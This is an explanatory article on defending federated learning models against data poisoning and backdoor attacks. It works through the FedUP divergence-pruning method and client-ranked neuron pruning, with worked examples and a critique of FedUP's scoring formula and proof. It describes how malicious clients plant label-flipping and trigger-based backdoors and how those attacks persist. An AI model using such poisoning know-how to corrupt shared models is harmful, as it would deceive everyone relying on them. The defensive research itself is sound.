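# Removing poison from federated models by pruning the weights on which benign and malicious clients diverge

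## Federated averaging, poisoned updates and the problem of overlap

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many people or organisations who own it. A server holds the shared, or global, model. The clients, which may be phones, cars or hospitals, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the altered copies. Google improved next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard, this way (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*). Because the raw data never leaves the client, the server cannot inspect it. In a poisoning attack, a malicious client trains its copy on deliberately corrupted examples, and the server mixes the result into the global model. Removing the client afterwards does not reverse the poisoning.

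### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights or connections. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each client $k$ makes a few training passes over its own examples, nudging the weights in whatever direction lowers the error, and returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average:

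$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the participating clients. A client's update is the change it makes in one round, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, so the rule can also be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$.

McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit-recognition networks and found that the result was bad if the networks had started from different random weights, but had a lower error than either network if they had started from the same ones. FedAvg relies on this by sending every client the same $w_t$ each round.

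Security researchers often drop the weight $n_k/n$ and count every client equally. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, and *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for cars that classify road surfaces, both do so because a malicious client could otherwise claim an enormous dataset and dominate the average.

### Ten clients and one weight

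In a simple example, a model is trained by ten equally weighted clients, three of them malicious, and one of its weights is currently 0.60. The error on the benign clients' data is lowest when this weight is 0.60, and the error on the malicious clients' data is lowest when it is −0.40. One round of local training moves the weight halfway to the value with the lowest error on that client's data.

| Round | Weight at start | Each benign update (7 clients) | Each malicious update (3 clients) | Average update | Weight at end |
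|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.150 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.450 | +0.075 | −0.425 | −0.075 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.113 | −0.388 | −0.038 | 0.338 |
| Many rounds later | 0.300 | +0.150 | −0.350 | 0 | 0.300 |

In round 1 the weight falls by 0.15. Ten clients who each sent −0.15 would have produced the same model, so nobody can tell from the new value which clients moved it. The server saw the ten separate updates during the round, but McMahan and colleagues advised against keeping them, to protect privacy. The problem is worse in the last row, where the weight has stopped moving and training seems to have converged, even though seven clients push it up and three push it down with equal total force every round.

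Now the server identifies the three attackers and bans them. The next round still starts from 0.30, because that value includes the updates from all earlier rounds. Liu and Papadimitratos call what remains "residual" poison, and note that a detector may have accepted the attackers' early updates as benign before it caught them.

Replaying the history without the attackers does not fix this either. Suppose the server had kept all the updates from rounds 1 and 2. The benign ones were 0 and +0.075, and adding them to the starting value gives 0.675. This is too high, because the benign clients sent +0.075 only after the poison had dragged the weight down. Liu and Papadimitratos include a correction term for this dependence in every round of their reconstruction formula, then drop it as an approximation. Computing it exactly would require knowing what the benign clients would have sent if the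 model had never been poisoned.

Continuing to train with only the seven benign clients corrects the weight in this example. The weight closes half the remaining gap each round and is within 0.01 of 0.60 after five rounds. This fading of behaviour that later training no longer reinforces is called natural forgetting. It works here because the benign clients' data affects this weight. If the weight mattered only for inputs that benign clients never see, their updates to it would always be zero and it would stay where the attackers left it.

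### Label flipping and backdoors

In a label-flipping attack, the malicious client gives some of its examples wrong labels but doesn't change the examples themselves. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) relabelled airplanes as birds, among other pairs, in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker doesn't need special software or any knowledge of the network. Liu and Papadimitratos study a more harmful version in which cars relabel uneven roads as smooth.

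Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack on a single class. Tolpegin and colleagues found that when 40% of clients were malicious, the model classified no images of the attacked class correctly, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Researchers therefore also count how many examples of the attacked class the model gives the label the attacker chose.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them all the same chosen label, so that the model learns to predict that label whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. The triggers in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) were a white square of 3×3 pixels in the corner of handwritten digits, a red X on photographs and a rare word in news texts. Here the attack success rate is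 the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label, and benign accuracy is the share of clean test inputs it classifies correctly. On the digits, with six malicious clients out of 20, the attack success rate was 99.8% and benign accuracy was 97.8%. A model trained without the attackers had the same benign accuracy, so testing only on clean data would not have revealed the backdoor.

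If the one-weight example is any guide, label flipping should also fade faster than the backdoor, because benign clients hold correctly labelled airplanes that contradict the flipped ones but no images with the attacker's white square. The evidence mostly fits. When Tolpegin and colleagues let attackers take part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, recognition of the attacked class recovered quickly and usually ended level with an unpoisoned run, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. But if even one malicious client took part in the final round, recognition of the attacked class ended about 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 than if none did.

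Dao and colleagues measured how long backdoors last by counting the rounds after the attackers stop in which the attack success rate stays above 50%. Backdoors with a fixed trigger lasted 263 of the 300 rounds they ran on CIFAR-10, and 48 rounds on a dataset of handwritten characters. Triggers that attackers optimise against the model lasted longer still, but they reached success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything. Part of their persistence therefore comes from an ordinary weakness of the network, which removing poison would not fix.

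### When benign clients also differ

The discussion so far treats the benign clients as interchangeable. McMahan and colleagues call client data IID (independent and identically distributed) when the examples are divided among the clients as if at random, and non-IID when a client's own data may not represent the data as a whole. Real data is usually non-IID because people photograph different things and drive on different roads.

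Experimenters imitate this by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the mixes are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, explain that all clients get the same mix as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and each client holds a single class as it approaches zero. FedAvg performs worse when $\alpha$ is low. In their most skewed settings, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1% before they changed how the server applies updates.

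"Non-IID" therefore covers a wide range of difficulty. Zhao and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, Liu and Papadimitratos use 1.0 by default, and Dao and colleagues list earlier papers on attacks and defences that use values from 0.2 to 0.9. The same value may also produce different amounts of skew. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so $\alpha = 1$ over ten classes means 0.1 per class. An experimenter who gives each class the full value gets much milder skew.

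### Attackers with clean data

A server that looked at individual updates could easily spot the malicious clients in the table, because in round 1 they sent −0.50 while everyone else sent 0. A careful attacker avoids standing out by training mostly on clean examples. In the label-flipping experiments for *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025), the pruning method at the centre of the later comparisons, each malicious client swaps only 10% of its labels.

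In the example, if nine tenths of a malicious client's data pulls towards 0.60 and one tenth towards −0.40, the client's error is lowest at about 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × (−0.40) = 0.50. Starting from 0.60, it now sends an update of −0.05, a tenth of what it sent before. If the benign clients are also non-IID, and the values that suit their data range from 0.45 to 0.75, their updates range from −0.075 to +0.075, and the malicious update falls well within that range.

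The disguise weakens the attack somewhat, since with identical benign clients this weight would now settle at 0.57 instead of 0.30. But a network has many weights, and small shifts add up. Romandini and colleagues found that with six such attackers among 20 clients and IID data, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attackers' labels to 60% of the poisoned examples. They call this measure accuracy on malicious data, shortened from here on to "malicious-data accuracy".

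Benign and malicious clients overlap in two ways. They change many of the same weights, as Romandini and colleagues also observed in a real network, and the size of the change to any one weight may not separate the groups. The server can average each group's updates to smooth out individual differences, but this works only if it has sorted the clients correctly, and it doesn't help with weights that both groups use. Pruning such a weight, which means setting it to zero, removes what the benign clients contributed along with the poison. The weight that the attackers moved from 0.60 to 0.30, for example, ends up at zero, even further from 0.60. The remaining clients then have to retrain it, which they can do if the pruning is soft, meaning that later training may change the zeroed weights.

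### What counts as success

The server has a poisoned global model and a list of the clients that poisoned it. The goal is to quickly produce a model that behaves as if those clients had never taken part, with help only from the benign clients, who are willing to keep training.

Retraining from scratch without those clients guarantees this, and researchers judge other methods against the resulting model, called the retrained baseline. Federated unlearning aims for a similar result with fewer resources. Ng and colleagues define its goal as a model that performs as closely as possible to the retrained one.

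The baseline matters because even a model trained without attackers makes some of the errors that an attack aims to cause. Some wet roads look dry, for example, and in one of Liu and Papadimitratos's set-ups an unattacked model classified 5.8% of "water" images as "dry", compared with 30.9% under attack. In Romandini and colleagues' label-flipping experiments, the retrained models' malicious-data accuracy ranged from 3% to 21%, depending on the dataset and how the clients' data differed. If a method reduced the 21% to 2%, it would have changed the model in some way that removing the attackers does not explain.

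Retraining is slow. It took between 19 and 75 rounds in Romandini and colleagues' poisoning experiments, which is bearable, but those used small models and at most 20 clients. Dao and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds before any attack began. During retraining, the old model is unsafe to use and its replacement is not ready. Ng and colleagues add that the original clients may no longer be available. A faster method has to match the baseline on both poison and benign accuracy with few recovery rounds, the extra training that repairs damage caused by the removal.

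Researchers disagree about where to intervene. FedUP compares the latest updates from benign and malicious clients, zeroes large weights on which they diverge most, and retrains briefly with the benign clients. Other pruning methods don't distinguish between clients. They remove the units that clean data barely activates, on the theory that a backdoor occupies capacity the normal task doesn't use. Some researchers propose steering poison into a separable part of the model during training, before any attacker has been identified, so that the server can discard that part later. Others don't try to locate the poison. They move the whole model away from what the malicious clients taught it, or disrupt it more bluntly, and then have the benign clients repair it.

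## Pruning the weights on which benign and malicious clients disagree

FedUP removes attackers' influence from a federated model just after the server has identified them, without restarting training. Researchers designed most earlier federated unlearning methods for clients that leave because they want their data erased and will help erase it. An attacker has no reason to help, and several attackers may be working together. Romandini (2025), in *Enhancing Federated Learning Through Distributed Ledger Technology Integration*, a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of FedUP, reviewed the existing methods and found a significant gap in how they handle such attackers.

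Romandini and colleagues accept that the server could ban the attackers and rely on natural forgetting to remove the poison, but they object that this takes many rounds once the model has converged. Instead, the server deliberately damages the model by zeroing a small share of its weights, aiming for those that the attackers have influenced most. This pushes the model out of the configuration that the attackers helped to shape, and the benign clients then train it into a new one.

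The server needs only what it already has at the end of a round, which is every client's latest model and the global model they all started from. For ten clients and a network of about 62,000 weights, this came to 2.7 megabytes. (An unrelated method has the same name: *FedUP: One-Shot Federated Unlearning via Centroid-Guided Plug-in Filters* (2026) describes a way of attaching filters to a model.)

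### The algorithm

Suppose a detector has flagged some of the clients in round $t$ as malicious. The server then takes these steps:

1. It averages the malicious clients' models, and separately averages the benign clients' models. For weight $j$, the two averages are $\bar w^M_j$ and $\bar w^B_j$.
2. It squares the difference between the two averages.
3. It multiplies the result by the value of the same weight in the previous global model, $w^{t-1}_j$. The product is the weight's divergence score.
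4. Within each layer, it sorts the weights by score and marks the top few percent. This share is the pruning rate, which ranged from 3% to 12% in the experiments with attackers.
5. It copies the benign average and sets the marked weights to zero, but only in dense and convolutional layers.
6. It sends the pruned model to the benign clients, who train it for a few recovery rounds exactly as they would in any other round.

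As a formula, the divergence score is

$$s_j = (\bar w^M_j-\bar w^B_j)^2 \times w^{t-1}_j$$

With 11 benign and nine malicious clients, averaging first saves the server from comparing 99 pairs of models. Because all the clients start the round from the same global model, the difference between two clients' models equals the difference between their updates, so the method works equally well if clients send only their updates.

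Step 3 accounts for weight size because a large weight usually affects the output more than a small one. A weight near zero has probably contributed little to the model's behaviour so far, even if the groups disagree about it.

Romandini and colleagues prune only dense layers, which connect each unit to every unit in the previous layer, and convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. They limit pruning to these layers because zeroing weights everywhere can badly degrade the network. ResNet-18, the network in their backdoor experiments, also has normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between the other layers. Any older poison in the normalisation layers stays until the benign clients train it out.

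Step 4 prunes the same share of weights from every eligible layer, however much the groups disagree about that layer. The server could instead rank all the network's weights together. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 81 papers, mostly about making networks smaller, and found that pruning the same share from every layer tends to do worse than either ranking all the weights together or choosing a share for each layer.

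Layers differ greatly in how much pruning they can tolerate. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han et al., 2015) pruned AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, and found its first convolutional layer the most sensitive. It kept 84% of the weights in that layer but only 9% in each of the two largest dense layers. It removed unimportant weights, so the figures don't carry over directly to FedUP, but removing important weights from a sensitive layer should, if anything, harm the model more.

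### The poison that the benign average already removes

Step 5 removes some poison before any pruning happens. In the earlier example with ten clients, one weight settled at 0.30, with benign updates of +0.15 and malicious updates of −0.35. At the end of a round, that weight is therefore 0.45 in the benign clients' models and −0.05 in the malicious clients' models. FedAvg would average all ten models and get 0.30 again. FedUP starts from the benign average, 0.45, so none of the attackers' updates from that round enter the model.

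One round of training has taken the benign clients only halfway from 0.30 back to 0.60, so some poison from earlier rounds remains. The server prunes to remove it.

For this weight alone, though, pruning slows the correction, because the benign clients then need six rounds instead of four to bring it within 0.01 of 0.60.

So if FedUP helps, it must be because of how weights work together. A network's output depends on many weights at once, and the combination that produces the attacker's label may stop working when some of its strongest weights are set to zero, even if a few of them end up further from the values they should have. The benign clients then relearn whatever they need to fit their own data, and no client relearns the attacker's combination. This fits the intuition Romandini and colleagues describe, that a well-aimed disturbance accelerates natural forgetting.

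### What a gap between the groups measures

Romandini and colleagues justify pruning the weights on which clients disagree by considering a model that has converged. For some weights, the current value suits both benign and malicious clients, so their updates are close to zero. The researchers take these weights to hold knowledge that all clients share, since malicious clients also have clean data. For other weights, the two groups' updates push toward different values and continue to oppose each other after the weight has stopped moving. The researchers expect the attackers' influence to be greatest where this conflict is greatest.

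They don't derive a relation between the gap and the attackers' influence, but the averaging rule gives one. Let $m$ be the fraction of clients that are malicious, all clients counting equally, and let $u_B$ and $u_M$ be the average benign and malicious updates to one weight. If the weight has settled, the updates cancel:

$$(1-m)\,u_B + m\,u_M = 0$$

This means that $u_B = -\frac{m}{1-m}\,u_M$, and the gap between the groups is

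$$u_M - u_B = \frac{u_M}{1-m}$$

In the ten-client example, $m$ is 0.3 and $u_M$ is −0.35, which gives a gap of −0.50. This matches the difference between −0.05 and 0.45.

The gap therefore shows how hard the attackers must keep pushing to hold a weight in place, which supports the intuition behind the method. But because $1-m$ is the same for every weight, ranking settled weights by their squared gaps gives the same order as ranking them by their squared malicious updates. The benign average adds no information to the ranking.

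The benign average becomes useful when weights are still changing. If the overall update to a weight is $u$, the gap between the malicious and benign averages is $(u_M-u)/(1-m)$, whether or not the weight has settled. When every client pushes a weight up by 0.2, the malicious update is large but the gap is zero, as it should be, because the attackers are doing the same as everyone else.

By the same algebra, the gap for a settled weight also equals $-u_B/m$. If we ignore the multiplication in step 3, FedUP therefore ranks highest the weights that the benign clients are already pulling back hardest. This is awkward because natural forgetting would initially move those same weights fastest once the attackers were gone.

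The comparison also misses poisoned weights that matter only for images with the attackers' white square. For such a weight, $u_B$ is zero, and once the weight has settled at the value the attackers want, $u_M$ must be zero too. The gap is then zero, so the weight gets the same score as one that holds knowledge all clients share.

Romandini and colleagues' two-way division omits this case, and how much that matters depends on how the model stores backdoors. FedUP did remove the backdoors in their experiments, so presumably those backdoors also relied on weights that benign clients use, or faded during the recovery rounds.

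Even for a contested weight, the gap measures how far apart the two groups move the weight in the current round, which may be a poor guide to how far the attackers have moved it since training began. Suppose the ten-client example had a second weight with the same preferred values as the first, but with so little effect on the error that a round of local training takes it only 5% of the way to them instead of half. It settles more slowly, but at the same 0.30, and contains just as much poison. Its gap is 0.05 instead of 0.50, and because FedUP squares the gap, the second weight's score is a hundredth of the first's. Romandini and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, which probably narrows the difference.

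As evidence that disagreement is concentrated, they plotted the squared differences after one training round with 20 clients, six of them malicious. Most were close to zero and a few were much larger. For a similar plot in the thesis, Romandini reported a skewness (a measure of how lopsided a distribution is) of 158 with IID data and 96 with non-IID data. Squaring differences that followed a bell curve would give a skewness of only about 2.8, so squaring alone doesn't explain the shape. But some layers learn faster than others, so two groups of benign clients might produce a similar distribution. The plots don't include that comparison.

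The thesis and the later paper also disagree about how clearly the groups separate. In the thesis, Romandini argues that benign and malicious contributions overlap more with IID data, so the server must prune more to remove the poison. In the later paper, IID data makes the malicious contributions stand out more, so the server can prune more. Both works recommend more pruning for IID data but for opposite reasons, which suggests that the theory is less settled than the procedure.

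### A five-weight example

The table shows a layer with five weights before training has fully settled. The last column uses the absolute value of the previous global weight.

| Weight | Previous global value | Benign average | Malicious average | Squared gap | Squared gap × absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.0784 | 0.0627 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.52 | 0.1296 | 0.1166 |
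| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1600 | 0.0080 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.0121 | 0.0036 |

At a pruning rate of 40%, which is unrealistically high but suits such a small layer, the server zeroes two weights. It chooses weights 1 and 2 using the scores in the last column. It then applies the mask to the benign average, so the benign clients receive (0, 0, 0.05, 0.61, 0.31).

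If the server ranked the weights by the squared gap alone, it would zero weights 2 and 3. The malicious clients changed weight 3 most, from 0.05 to 0.45, but the value 0.45 exists only in their models, which the server has already discarded. The benign average is still 0.05, so zeroing the weight would hardly change the model. Multiplying the squared gap by the previous global value spares weight 3 and makes the server more likely to prune weights that were already large when the round began, where older poison can do more harm.

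If the server zeroed the weights that were largest in the malicious average alone, it would choose weights 2 and 4. Both groups agree about weight 4, so removing it would take something useful from the benign clients without reducing the disagreement. Romandini and colleagues tried a rule of this kind in an ablation (a test that changes one part of a method), and the model took longer to recover.

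The example also shows that the score ignores direction, because it squares the gap. The malicious clients pull weight 1 from 0.80 towards 0.50 and weight 2 from −0.90 towards −0.52. Both changes are towards zero, so pruning moves these weights further in the direction the attackers want. They pull weight 3 away from zero, so pruning it would oppose them. A score that kept the direction could favour weights that the attackers had enlarged, where pruning is more likely to undo their work.

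### Signed or absolute values

In their printed algorithm, Romandini and colleagues use the formula for $s_j$ above, which multiplies the squared difference by the signed global weight rather than its absolute value. In the example, this gives weight 2 a score of −0.1166, so it drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the server zeroes weights 1 and 3 instead.

In a real network, the server would be very unlikely to prune any negative weights at pruning rates of 3% to 12%. Every negative weight would have a score of zero or less, so the server would prune one only after running out of positive weights with a gap, and a typical layer has plenty of both signs. The more the malicious clients disagreed with the benign ones on a negative weight, the less likely the server would be to prune it.

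This is almost certainly unintended. The paper says that the server selects "the highest magnitude weights that differ the most", and it justifies the multiplication by the greater influence of large weights, which has nothing to do with sign. But Romandini's thesis repeats both the multiplication and the explanation, and there seems to be no public code to show which version the experiments used.

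If the code takes absolute values, the printed line is a harmless slip. If it doesn't, the published results come from pruning almost only positive weights and are little evidence about the method described. Such pruning would also be lopsided, because most units in a network like ResNet-18 output values of zero or more, so removing positive weights can only lower the total signal that reaches the next unit. Anyone who reimplements FedUP should try both versions, though the authors more likely intended the absolute value.

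### Compression in reverse

FedUP takes its basic procedure from research on making networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the network's error when someone deletes it. Deleting each weight in turn to find out would take far too long, so they estimated the change as

$$\text{saliency}_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{jj}\,w_j^2$$

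Here $h_{jj}$ is the second derivative of the error, which measures how sharply the error curves as weight $j$ changes. They deleted the weights with the lowest saliency and retrained the network. In a handwritten-digit recogniser with 2,578 adjustable parameters, they could remove about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance.

Han and colleagues used a cruder rule. They removed every connection whose weight was below a threshold and retrained the rest, which cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without reducing its accuracy. Blalock and colleagues found that nearly all the methods in their survey train the network, score its parts, remove some, and train again.

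FedUP follows this pattern too, but it removes weights that contribute a lot to the output, as long as benign and malicious clients disagree about them, whereas compression removes the weights that contribute least. Romandini and colleagues expect accuracy to fall at first and count on the benign clients to restore it.

They cite *Optimal Brain Damage* for the idea that larger weights have more influence, but that paper only partly supports the idea. Le Cun and colleagues accept size as a reasonable first guess when other things are equal, then set out to replace it. In their experiment, deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size.

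*Second order derivatives for network pruning* develops this line of work further and warns more bluntly that pruning by size often removes the wrong weights, because small ones can be necessary for low error. FedUP could similarly give a low score to a small weight that matters a great deal to the attackers' task. Han and colleagues' results show that pruning by size can work well in practice, but they needed size only to find weights that a network could do without, whereas FedUP uses it to help find the weights on which one particular behaviour depends.

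Using the saliency formula instead would not be straightforward, because Le Cun and colleagues assume that training has reached a minimum, where the slope of the error is zero and only its curvature matters. At a contested weight, neither group's error is at its minimum, which is why both groups are still trying to change it. To estimate how zeroing the weight would affect the attackers' task, a server would need the slope as well as the curvature.

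*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025), which came out in the same month as FedUP, does use second derivatives. The method resets the parameters most sensitive to the data the model should forget, then retrains briefly. This is a more direct way to find which weights depend on that data. But if the derivatives have to come from the client that holds the data, an attacker can refuse to send them or send false ones. FedUP needs nothing from the attackers except the models they have already sent.

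The idea behind soft pruning appears in *Optimal Brain Damage*, where Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights by setting them to zero and freezing them there, but mentioned that deleted weights could also be allowed to adapt again. He, Kang and colleagues (2018) built a method on that variation in *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. After each pass through the training data, they zeroed the filters with the smallest overall size, let all the filters keep learning, and then chose a new set to zero. They removed filters permanently only after training had finished.

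Yang He and colleagues wanted to find parts the network could do without while preserving its full capacity to learn. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they cut the computation in a 101-layer network by more than 42%, and its accuracy rose slightly by one common measure. FedUP prunes to remove poison rather than to shrink the network. The server prunes only once and zeroes individual weights instead of whole filters. The benign clients are then meant to train new values for those weights.

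A weight set to zero can start learning again straight away, because its gradient depends on the signal coming into it and the error further along, not on its own value. Han and colleagues noticed an exception. If every connection leading out of a unit is zero, no error signal gets back to the connections leading into it, and they stop learning from the data. Pruning a tenth of a layer's weights is unlikely to cut off many units this way, unless the high scores cluster on a few of them.

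A weight set to zero passes on no signal, but zero is not an estimate of what the weight would have been without the attack. After soft pruning, the weight can still return to its poisoned value if the benign data and the rest of the network favour it. This seems unlikely for a contested weight, since the benign clients were pulling it away from that value all along. If the benign data has no effect on the weight, it stays at zero, which is a good outcome for a backdoor weight if the server manages to select it for pruning.

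### What the method assumes

Romandini and colleagues support their approach with a thought experiment. Not all weights contribute equally to a prediction, so some subset must be responsible for the model's predictions on malicious data. If we pruned one weight at a time until the model could no longer make those predictions, they argue, all the malicious weights would be gone and only benign ones would remain. The model would still have useful knowledge, so it should recover in fewer rounds than training a new model would take.

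Enough pruning will plausibly break the attackers' behaviour, but that doesn't mean the weights divide neatly into malicious and benign ones, and the overlap observed in the paper itself suggests that they don't. The argument also depends on the divergence score ranking the important poisoned weights near the top. If they rank near the bottom, the server will destroy most of the benign knowledge before it reaches them.

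The FedUP paper also states a theorem that the method effectively removes the influence of malicious clients as long as they are a minority. In the proof, a benign majority allows a detector to identify the malicious clients. At convergence, benign updates are small and consistent with each other, while malicious updates conflict with them. FedUP removes the malicious influence by pruning the weights with the greatest conflict, since these are the most likely to have been affected.

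The proof restates the original intuition and assumes the crucial step. It does not show that the weights on which benign and malicious clients disagree most contain most of the poison, or that zeroing a fixed share of them is enough.

The benign majority matters to the detector and helps in the recovery rounds, but it doesn't affect the score. If the two groups were swapped, every squared gap would stay the same and the server would mark the same weights. Only the detector's list determines which average the server keeps and which clients it bans, so FedUP inherits the detector's mistakes.

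Under the threat model, attackers may collude and may know exactly how the server combines the updates. But they can't see the benign clients' updates, which travel encrypted, or interfere with the server, which Romandini and colleagues assume to be honest. The server limits how often it prunes so that attackers can't degrade the model by repeatedly triggering pruning.

The server must be able to inspect each client's model separately, which is in tension with the privacy goals of federated learning. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without access to the individual ones. A server that has only the sum can't compute separate benign and malicious averages, so it can't run FedUP as published.

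FedUP also works only if the attackers are misbehaving in the round that the server examines. Romandini and colleagues set up their experiments this way, reasoning that a detector catches clients while they are sending poison. An attacker who planted a backdoor 50 rounds ago and has trained honestly since would send updates much like everyone else's. Even if the server identified that attacker, FedUP would have little evidence of which weights to prune, because it uses the attackers' latest updates to find old poison.

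## Pruning the units that clean data barely uses

In an older approach to pruning, the defender looks directly for the part of the network that recognises the trigger, so the method doesn't depend on the attackers' latest updates. The defender runs clean data through the model and notes which neurons, the units that make up each layer, hardly respond. Under the inactive-neuron hypothesis, a backdoor is mostly in these neurons because the normal task barely uses them, so removing them should disable the backdoor with little loss of benign accuracy. FedUP instead removes influential weights.

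The hypothesis comes from research on non-federated training. Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), credit Gu and colleagues with finding that images with a trigger activate neurons that clean images normally don't. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg built a defence on this finding, Fine-Pruning (2018). They ranked the neurons in the last convolutional layer by their average activation (output) on clean data and pruned the least active ones first, stopping before accuracy fell too far. They then trained the network briefly on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

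In principle, this approach handles the case that FedUP's divergence score misses, where part of the network matters only for images with the attackers' white square. A neuron that responds only to that square is inactive on clean images, no matter how long ago the attackers trained it. The approach does little against label flipping, because a mislabelled airplane image has no trigger and activates the same neurons as any other airplane image.

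### Ranking neurons without seeing the data

Fine-Pruning needs clean data, which a federated server usually lacks. Wu and colleagues therefore had the clients measure neuron activations, and published fuller tests in a 2022 conference version, *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*. After training, each client runs its own data through the model and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. A neuron here is one filter, and its activation is the sum of its outputs across the image.

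The clients don't send these averages, which might reveal something about their data and which an attacker could distort with one enormous number. They send either ranks or votes. With ranks, the server averages the position $R_{i,n}$ that each of the $N$ clients gives to neuron $i$:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{i,n}$$

In the voting version, the server announces a pruning rate, and each client votes to remove that share of the neurons, choosing the ones least active on its own data. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well. In both versions, the server then removes neurons in the resulting order, checking accuracy on a small validation set as it goes. If it has no such set, the clients measure accuracy instead.

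Pruning alone was unreliable. Wu and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, using ten clients who each held only three of the ten digits. One client was malicious and enlarged its update so that averaging wouldn't dilute it. They tried 18 combinations of a true digit and the label the attacker wanted it to receive. Ranking brought the attack success rate below 10% in five of them, and voting did so in seven. In all the other cases the success rate stayed above 97%, even though the server had removed between 30 and 40 of the layer's 50 neurons.

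In the two cases that Wu and colleagues plotted, removing the 30 or so least active neurons affected neither the normal task nor the backdoor, because those neurons were unused. The neurons that carried the backdoor were pruned later, close to the ones needed to classify clean digits. Pruning worked when the attacker wanted nines read as twos, because attack success collapsed shortly before benign accuracy did. But when the attacker wanted nines read as zeros, benign accuracy fell first. A server with no triggered images can't distinguish these cases and has to stop pruning when accuracy drops. Wu and colleagues concluded that benign and backdoor behaviour sometimes use the same neurons.

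### Cutting off extreme weights

They added a second step for backdoors that survive. They reasoned that most of the remaining neurons support the correct label, so the few that support the attacker's label can prevail only if some values are unusually large. The server normalises the model's inputs, calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in the last convolutional layer, and zeroes every weight outside the range

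$$\mu - \Delta\sigma \le w \le \mu + \Delta\sigma$$

The server starts with a large $\Delta$ and lowers it until accuracy falls to a chosen limit. For example, if the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 3, the server zeroes every weight above 0.15 or below −0.15. Like FedUP, this method removes large weights, but it doesn't compare clients, so it doesn't need a list of attackers.

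The second step, cutting off extreme weights, depends on the pruning done in the first. In a small network, with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, cutting off extreme weights without pruning reduced the attack success rate from over 99% to an average of 3.2%. In a network with 20 and 50 neurons, the average was still 42.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in the larger network can work without extreme weights by spreading over many spare neurons, which pruning removes.

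Between the two steps, the clients can fine-tune the pruned model for about ten rounds to recover lost accuracy. The attackers also take part, because the method never identifies them, and they rebuild some of the backdoor. The server therefore adjusts the weights last. The table gives averages over nine attacks on each of two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

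| Stage | Fashion-MNIST: benign accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 88.1% | 99.7% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Pruning only | 82.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 46.6% |
| Pruning and weight adjustment | 82.5% | 1.9% | 71.1% | 13.0% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning and weight adjustment | 86.4% | 6.4% | 71.5% | 32.7% |

In the best-known result, the full method cut attack success on Fashion-MNIST to 6.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Pruning alone left an average attack success of 23.6%, but that average is misleading because seven of the nine attacks fell to 12% or less and the other two stayed near 90%.

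CIFAR-10 was a harder test, in which the attackers split the trigger into four pieces and each trained on one. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 0.4 points and more than doubled the attack success rate. The reduction of over 70 points that Wu and colleagues highlight for CIFAR-10 comes from the version without fine-tuning. A server that already knew who the attackers were could exclude them from fine-tuning, and would probably do better.

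### Whether attackers can falsify the reports

Romandini and colleagues object to an earlier federated pruning method, apparently this one, because it relies on extra information from clients, which malicious clients may withhold or falsify. An attacker may not even have to lie, because its training data includes triggered images that activate the backdoor neurons, so an honest report helps protect them from pruning.

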